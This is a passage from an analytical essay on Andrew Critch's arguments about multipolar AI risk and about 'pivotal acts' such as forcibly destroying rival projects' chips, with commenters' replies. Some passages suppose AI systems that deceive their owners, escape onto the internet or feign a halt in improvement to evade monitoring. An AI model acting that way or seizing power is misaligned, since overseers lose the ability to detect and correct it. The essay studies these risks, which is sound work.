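His second reply explains why the meetings might stop. At first the board and the AI meet often, which makes the AI better aligned. Then the board notices that the meetings are slowing the company down and, under pressure from competition, tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but it obeys. Every company's board would prefer that they all slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

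Christiano also argued that preserving human values puts a company at very little disadvantage, so competition need not eliminate the companies that do it. This seems right about money. Suppose one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year, while another gives 1% of its profits to people and grows by 9.9%. After 50 years, the second company is only about 4% smaller. But waiting for slow human decisions holds a fast company back, so Christiano's argument works better for paying people than for consulting them. A company that pays its shareholders well but stops consulting them is close to the one in Critch's story.

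Another commenter doubted that real economies are as efficient as the story requires. Large companies can survive for a long time without adopting the best methods, and customers may object to automation. That would give people more time to reach an agreement, but they would still need one.

On Critch's account, a bargain that lets all the boards slow down together would help most. State laws do something like this on a small scale by imposing similar duties on every large developer that does business in the state, so that none falls behind the others by complying. But these laws don't require companies to keep people involved in their decisions, and they don't apply to a company that operates only in China.

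### Critch's turn to healthcare

In the 2021 discussion, Critch gave a 10% or higher chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on control of AI this century until humanity died out. He gave at most about 3% to a single power taking over the world. By October 2024 he was far more pessimistic, with about a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He placed 28 of those 35 percentage points before 2030. He gave another 50% to extinction through gradual automation of the economy, like the production web, with the last people dying between about 2040 and 2050 in most cases. This left a 15% chance of survival.

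The two risks don't overlap in Critch's estimate. He gave humanity a 65% chance of keeping control of the first AGI systems, but in about 77% of those cases (50 out of 65), the gradual process still kills everyone. So by his numbers, even if companies built only controllable AGI, humanity would be more likely to die out than to survive. The figures are personal judgments, and Critch offered no calculation that others could check.

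He had also come to think obedient AI could be part of the problem. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to accept machines replacing humanity, an attitude he calls successionism, and to gain power as the economy automated. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1%, and perhaps as many as 10%, of AI developers already felt this way. That is one person's impression, but it matters to his argument because AI that obeys a successionist is dangerous to everyone else even though it is under control.

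Critch still supported regulation. He thought the best protection against losing control of AI was government rules that allowed most uses of it but strictly banned fully automated AI research and development. Such rules are closer to what critics demanded in 2026 than his 2022 campaign against flashy agents was. But he had been moving away from shaming for some time. In May 2023 he published a list of priorities, calling in its title for "more empathy" and "less vilification of OpenAI", and in the 2024 post he asked people worried about AI to start businesses.

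Critch wanted more companies in industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. These companies would earn money from keeping people alive and well, and would lobby for laws that help do so. He described this as regulatory capture by humanity, with humanity as a special interest group competing with machines. He also thought products persuade people better than arguments do, and wrote that the release of ChatGPT with GPT-4 had done more to make policymakers aware of AGI than all the earlier reports combined. His own business would collect a patient's medical records, research a health question with AI and help the patient prepare for a doctor's appointment. He still spent a day or more each week on the control problem.

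A commenter asked how people could keep regulators on their side without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people would have to keep some of that power to survive. He chose healthcare partly because people still have influence over it as customers. Another reader thought machines could expand so much faster that any industry serving only people would soon be too small to matter. For example, a hospital chain could grow every year and still lose political influence if the companies supplying its AI grew ten times as fast.

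## How does steering companies differ from a pivotal act?

A pivotal act is a single, large act that moves humanity off a dangerous path, such as one AI project forcibly stopping all the others. Critch's *Tech company singularities* never mentions pivotal acts, but he published it in May 2022, between two posts that criticize them: *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) on 19 April and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) on 17 June. Together, the three posts describe an alternative to attacking rivals, in which a powerful company makes useful products and supports regulation, and many institutions share the job of stopping dangerous projects.

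### What counts as a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" comes from Yudkowsky's circle. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky helped found, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, because AI would be as dangerous afterwards as before. A measure that raised the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90% would qualify, but one that raised it from 50% to 51% would not, though it would be very welcome. The definition is deliberately strict because researchers could otherwise justify almost any comfortable project, such as a paper on robotic cars and unemployment, by tracing some indirect path from it to human survival.

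This definition doesn't require force. One of Arbital's examples is a limited AI that copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would get about 27 years of thinking time per day to work on making AI safe.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is far more drastic. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he argues that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. A project with a safe AGI would therefore have to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one, and he suggests it could "burn all GPUs", the chips that run most AI. In a passage Critch quotes in his June post, Yudkowsky writes that this would stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later, while using a chatbot to improve public debate would not. He thinks no weak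 pivotal act exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other project.

Critch agrees with that last point, which is largely why he doesn't want any single actor to try. He wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky was recommending that AI developers burn other people's chips. Yudkowsky replied that he had picked the example "to be frank about these things being scary".

### Critch's case against planning one

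In the April post, Critch writes that dozens of people had given him an argument for shutting down all rival projects, and that at least a dozen people he met seriously wanted AI companies to do it. The argument is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of those will probably build an unsafe AGI later. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware, perhaps with nanotechnology or with drones carrying small electromagnetic-pulse devices, which disable electronics.

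Critch accepts both premises, but he would change the second to say that "the world" lets the other projects continue. He argues that if the whole world can stop unsafe projects, the first group needn't do it alone. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to neutral, influential people who hadn't believed such things were possible or worrying. Those people can then help bring in regulation.

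One reader still doubted the second premise, arguing that the owner of a safe AGI could use it to make people more resilient, for instance by producing vaccines against new viruses, deterring attacks or helping rivals reach agreements. The same reader admitted that careful work takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the safe one. But if defense is fairly easy, the world would have less need for a pivotal act or a global shutdown of other projects.

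Critch also thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would stop trusting it, and as it grew, its own employees would start to suspect new colleagues who held ordinary opinions. People who left would tell rivals about the plan, and the rivals would fear for their property and perhaps their lives and race to get AGI first. If the company obtained a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. In June, Critch added that the chief executive would have another worry, since a developer willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also walk out with the company's own AGI on a thumb drive.

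A LessWrong commenter thought the company's initial attitude hardly mattered, because an aligned AGI would talk its owners out of a pivotal act if it was a bad idea and into one if it was a good idea. But most of the harms on Critch's list would happen while the company was still building the AGI, when its rivals could not know that the AGI would give good advice.

Critch thinks humanity should develop tools for destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. These would do less damage than explosives. But he objects to AI developers planning to build and use such tools, partly because an AGI that directed the attack might be deceiving its owners.

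His idea of force is also broad, covering hacking, physical sabotage, threats, and "social sabotage", in which a company uses AI to generate media campaigns that get its competitors shut down by legal means. A month later, he urged people to shame companies that built the wrong kind of AI. The two positions are compatible if what matters is who runs the campaign. Scientists and investors who criticize a company are outsiders with many different interests, whereas an AI company that runs an automated campaign against its competitors is trying to beat them.

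### Pivotal processes and the AI immune system

In the June post, Critch proposes an alternative to a pivotal act. He still wants humanity to change course sharply, and he calls the resulting situation a pivotal outcome. But he rejects having one person, institution or AI bring about the whole change. He calls it a pivotal process when several countries and companies each bring about part of the change.

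Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them, and governments installed them in their own territories.

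Critch prefers the process for two main reasons. He considers it safer because it can happen piece by piece. He also considers it easier in some ways, because nobody has to hide a plan that would alarm everyone else or staff a laboratory with people who think like "villains", a word he takes from the researcher John Wentworth. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

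### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the "world global dictatorship" that controlled the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. In his view, the immune system sounds less frightening than burning chips only because Critch left out the details, and nobody can judge whether a proposal is less frightening until it is described in more detail.

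This is a strong reply to the example. Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would work so that he could discuss how it might come about. But how it might come about is hard to separate from whether it would work, since countries will decide whether to join based on what it would do to them. Governments could control the emitters on their own territory without a world dictatorship, but they would still have to decide what to do about a country that refused. Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case, so even the harsh version that Yudkowsky describes might not be enough by that standard.

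Two other commenters discussed whether anyone could build the system. One, a career hardware and software engineer, thought it could be protected fairly well against hackers but had no idea how it would recognize a rogue AI. The engineer also suspected that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would in practice be a missile with a special warhead, which would be a problem if the suspected AI was in China or Russia. A system that checked ten billion devices a day and wrongly flagged one in a billion would pick out ten innocent targets every day. The engineer suggested that people review each alarm before firing, which would help but would also give a rogue AI more time. The other commenter pointed out that a detector needs frequent updates to recognize new kinds of AI, and that every update gives an attacker another way in.

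### Should people avoid talking about pivotal acts?

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as shameful. Suppose, he argued, that Critch is right that humanity probably won't need a pivotal act, but there is a 10% chance that it will. If people who take the idea seriously are afraid to discuss it, nobody will have worked out a good version by the time it is needed. Bensinger himself thought that most of humanity's hope lay in somebody carrying out a pivotal act. He preferred to look for one less destructive than burning chips, and suggested running thousands of very fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and intervene locally.

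Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether stigma does more good than harm. If, for example, stigma cut the chance of a successful pivotal act from 20% to 10% in Bensinger's 10% of cases, it would lower humanity's overall chance of survival by one percentage point. To make up for this, it would have to raise the chance of survival by a little over one point in the other 90%. It might do so by making governments and companies more willing to trust people who worry about AI, as another commenter thought. Critch could reasonably believe that the gain would be large enough, but a small change in the assumptions would favor Bensinger.

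Bensinger also distinguished making an AI project safer from making humanity safer. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked many tests to reduce the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but the resulting shortage did much more harm. Similarly, an AI project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but humanity may be more likely to suffer one. Bensinger expected that once any group knew how to build AGI, some AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless somebody intervened. Careful projects would already be slower than careless ones, so slowing them further with committees and procedures at that stage could be fatal.

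### Can anyone persuade the institutions?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. According to the commenter, people who discuss pivotal acts usually imagine a world where they worry about extinction and most powerful organizations don't. Telling them that shutting down AI projects is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. The commenter wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", but agreed with Critch that openly advocating forceful acts does harm.

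The objection also applies to the June post, because Critch doesn't explain how to get dozens of countries to agree. His best answer is still the demonstration, since people who ignore an argument may respond to something they can see. He later concluded that ChatGPT had done more to alert policymakers than years of reports had. Another commenter on the April post thought that a shock can change officials' priorities without making them wiser, so it helps to have plans ready beforehand. For example, if someone had met all the relevant regulators and built vaccine factories before COVID-19, approval would have come much faster.

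Another commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, defended Critch by criticizing the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that it leads people to look for a few dramatic events and ignore small shifts that add up. The commenter's example was a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. If the process worked and each year won over a fifth of those still unconvinced, about two thirds would be convinced after five years and almost 90% after ten, though no single year would look pivotal.

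Bensinger answered that complicated plans have more places to fail. When a process has many participants, people may also not notice that it lacks the step that is supposed to save the world. This is a fair criticism of the immune system, which depends on a detector that nobody knows how to build. It applies less to the developers in Kulveit's example, because each person who starts to take safety seriously helps a little even if the rest of the process fails.

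### Three disagreements about the future

The two sides differ partly because they expect AI to progress in different ways. *Continuity Assumptions*, a LessWrong post from June 2022, contrasts progress that resembles a cliff with progress that resembles a very steep but climbable slope. On the slope, there are intermediate systems, so developers might see an AI that tries to deceive them and does it badly before they meet one that does it well. They could then slow down, test their methods and show other people the evidence. At the cliff, the first AI that can deceive people convincingly may also be the first that can kill them. Critch's plan needs progress to resemble the slope, because a company must have alarming evidence to show while there is still time to act on it.

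A commenter on that post asked what good a slope would be if an AI went from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. The reply was that developers with sensible monitoring could stop halfway. Another commenter wondered how the developers would recognize the halfway point, since a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving.

The important thing is therefore how fast AI improves compared with how fast people respond. Even steady progress can be too fast for a pivotal process that runs through legislatures. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, fairly smoothly. At that rate, if a law took two years to pass, AI would by then be able to complete tasks 64 times as long as it could at the start.

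They also disagree about how likely disaster is if nobody does anything unusual. Kulveit suggested that people who expect disaster will accept a gamble that more hopeful people would refuse. Bensinger rejected this description because he sees a pivotal act as the key to a particular lock, not a gamble for its own sake. Critch's forecasts suggest that pessimism doesn't necessarily lead people to support pivotal acts. By 2024 he gave humanity only a 15% chance of survival, but he still preferred regulation and businesses that serve people to a forcible shutdown. He opposes pivotal acts despite his pessimism because he thinks planning one makes disaster more likely.

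The disagreement about institutions is the easiest to check. By late 2026, governments had responded to AI with disclosure rules and voluntary audits. That is more than the bleakest view of institutions would lead us to expect, but no government is close to having the power to shut down rogue AI wherever it appears. These responses support Critch's belief that officials respond to evidence, and give much less support to the hope that they will respond strongly enough.

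### What a fully general company could do to its rivals

One reader of the April post said that realistic plans need some technical and some political ability, and that having more of one reduces the need for the other. At the extremes, a person who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need nobody's permission, and a dictator of the whole world would need no special technology. Critch liked this, and added that technical ability mainly helps people act alone while political ability mainly helps them cooperate.

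This creates a problem for his own plan, because a tech company singularity would give one company many of the abilities that a pivotal act requires. A company that could become a leader in cybersecurity within a year could probably break into its rivals' computers. If it could lead the arms industry, it could build machines to destroy their chips, and if it could lead advertising, it could run the media campaigns that Critch counts as social sabotage. Under Critch's definition, a fully general tech company would need only its board and chief executive to agree before it started using these abilities.

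Leading an industry is still different from attacking it, because a company wins customers under the protection of the law and would lose that protection if it started destroying data centers. It would probably also face a military response. So a company could be fully general and yet be unable to stop every AI project in the world, particularly one belonging to a nuclear-armed state.

The company might be able to hold back its rivals without sabotage, though. It could become a leading chipmaker and refuse to sell to other AI developers. Other chipmakers could still supply them, since Critch's definition doesn't require a monopoly, but if the company then bought most of the remaining supply, it could set its rivals back a long way. This involves no hacking, drones or threats, so his April objections to force mostly don't apply. It could still be a pivotal act by the standard of the June post,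 because a single institution would be imposing the change on everyone else.

Critch's distinction between a company that helps regulators and one that attacks its rivals therefore depends heavily on the company's intentions, which rivals can't observe well. If they learned that a competitor could enter any industry in a year, they might fear it and race to catch up even if it had never considered a pivotal act. The demonstrations to officials that Critch recommends could make this worse, because they would also prove to competitors how capable the company's AI is.

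In 2022, Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favor pivotal acts. He based this on what people at successful AI companies had told him, but a company planning one would have had good reason to hide it. Even if those people were sincere, none of the companies had the power to carry out a pivotal act at the time. A board might find the argument Critch rejected much more tempting once it had that power and believed that a careless rival was a few months from building an AGI that could kill everyone. Employees could refuse to take part, but they would have less influence if AI was doing most of their work.

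If several companies became fully general at about the same time, none could easily overpower the others. But they would be competing under the conditions that lead to multipolar failure, and would need a way to slow down together. If only one company became fully general, the others would have little to bargain with.

His April distinction suggests a partial answer. If AI companies shouldn't control the tools for shutting down dangerous AI, someone else has to, and the tools must work even against the strongest company. Governments are the obvious candidates, but a fully general tech company would probably be better than any government at building such tools and at defending its own data centers against them. To be able to stop the company, a government would have to obtain the tools before the company became fully general or buy them from a competitor.
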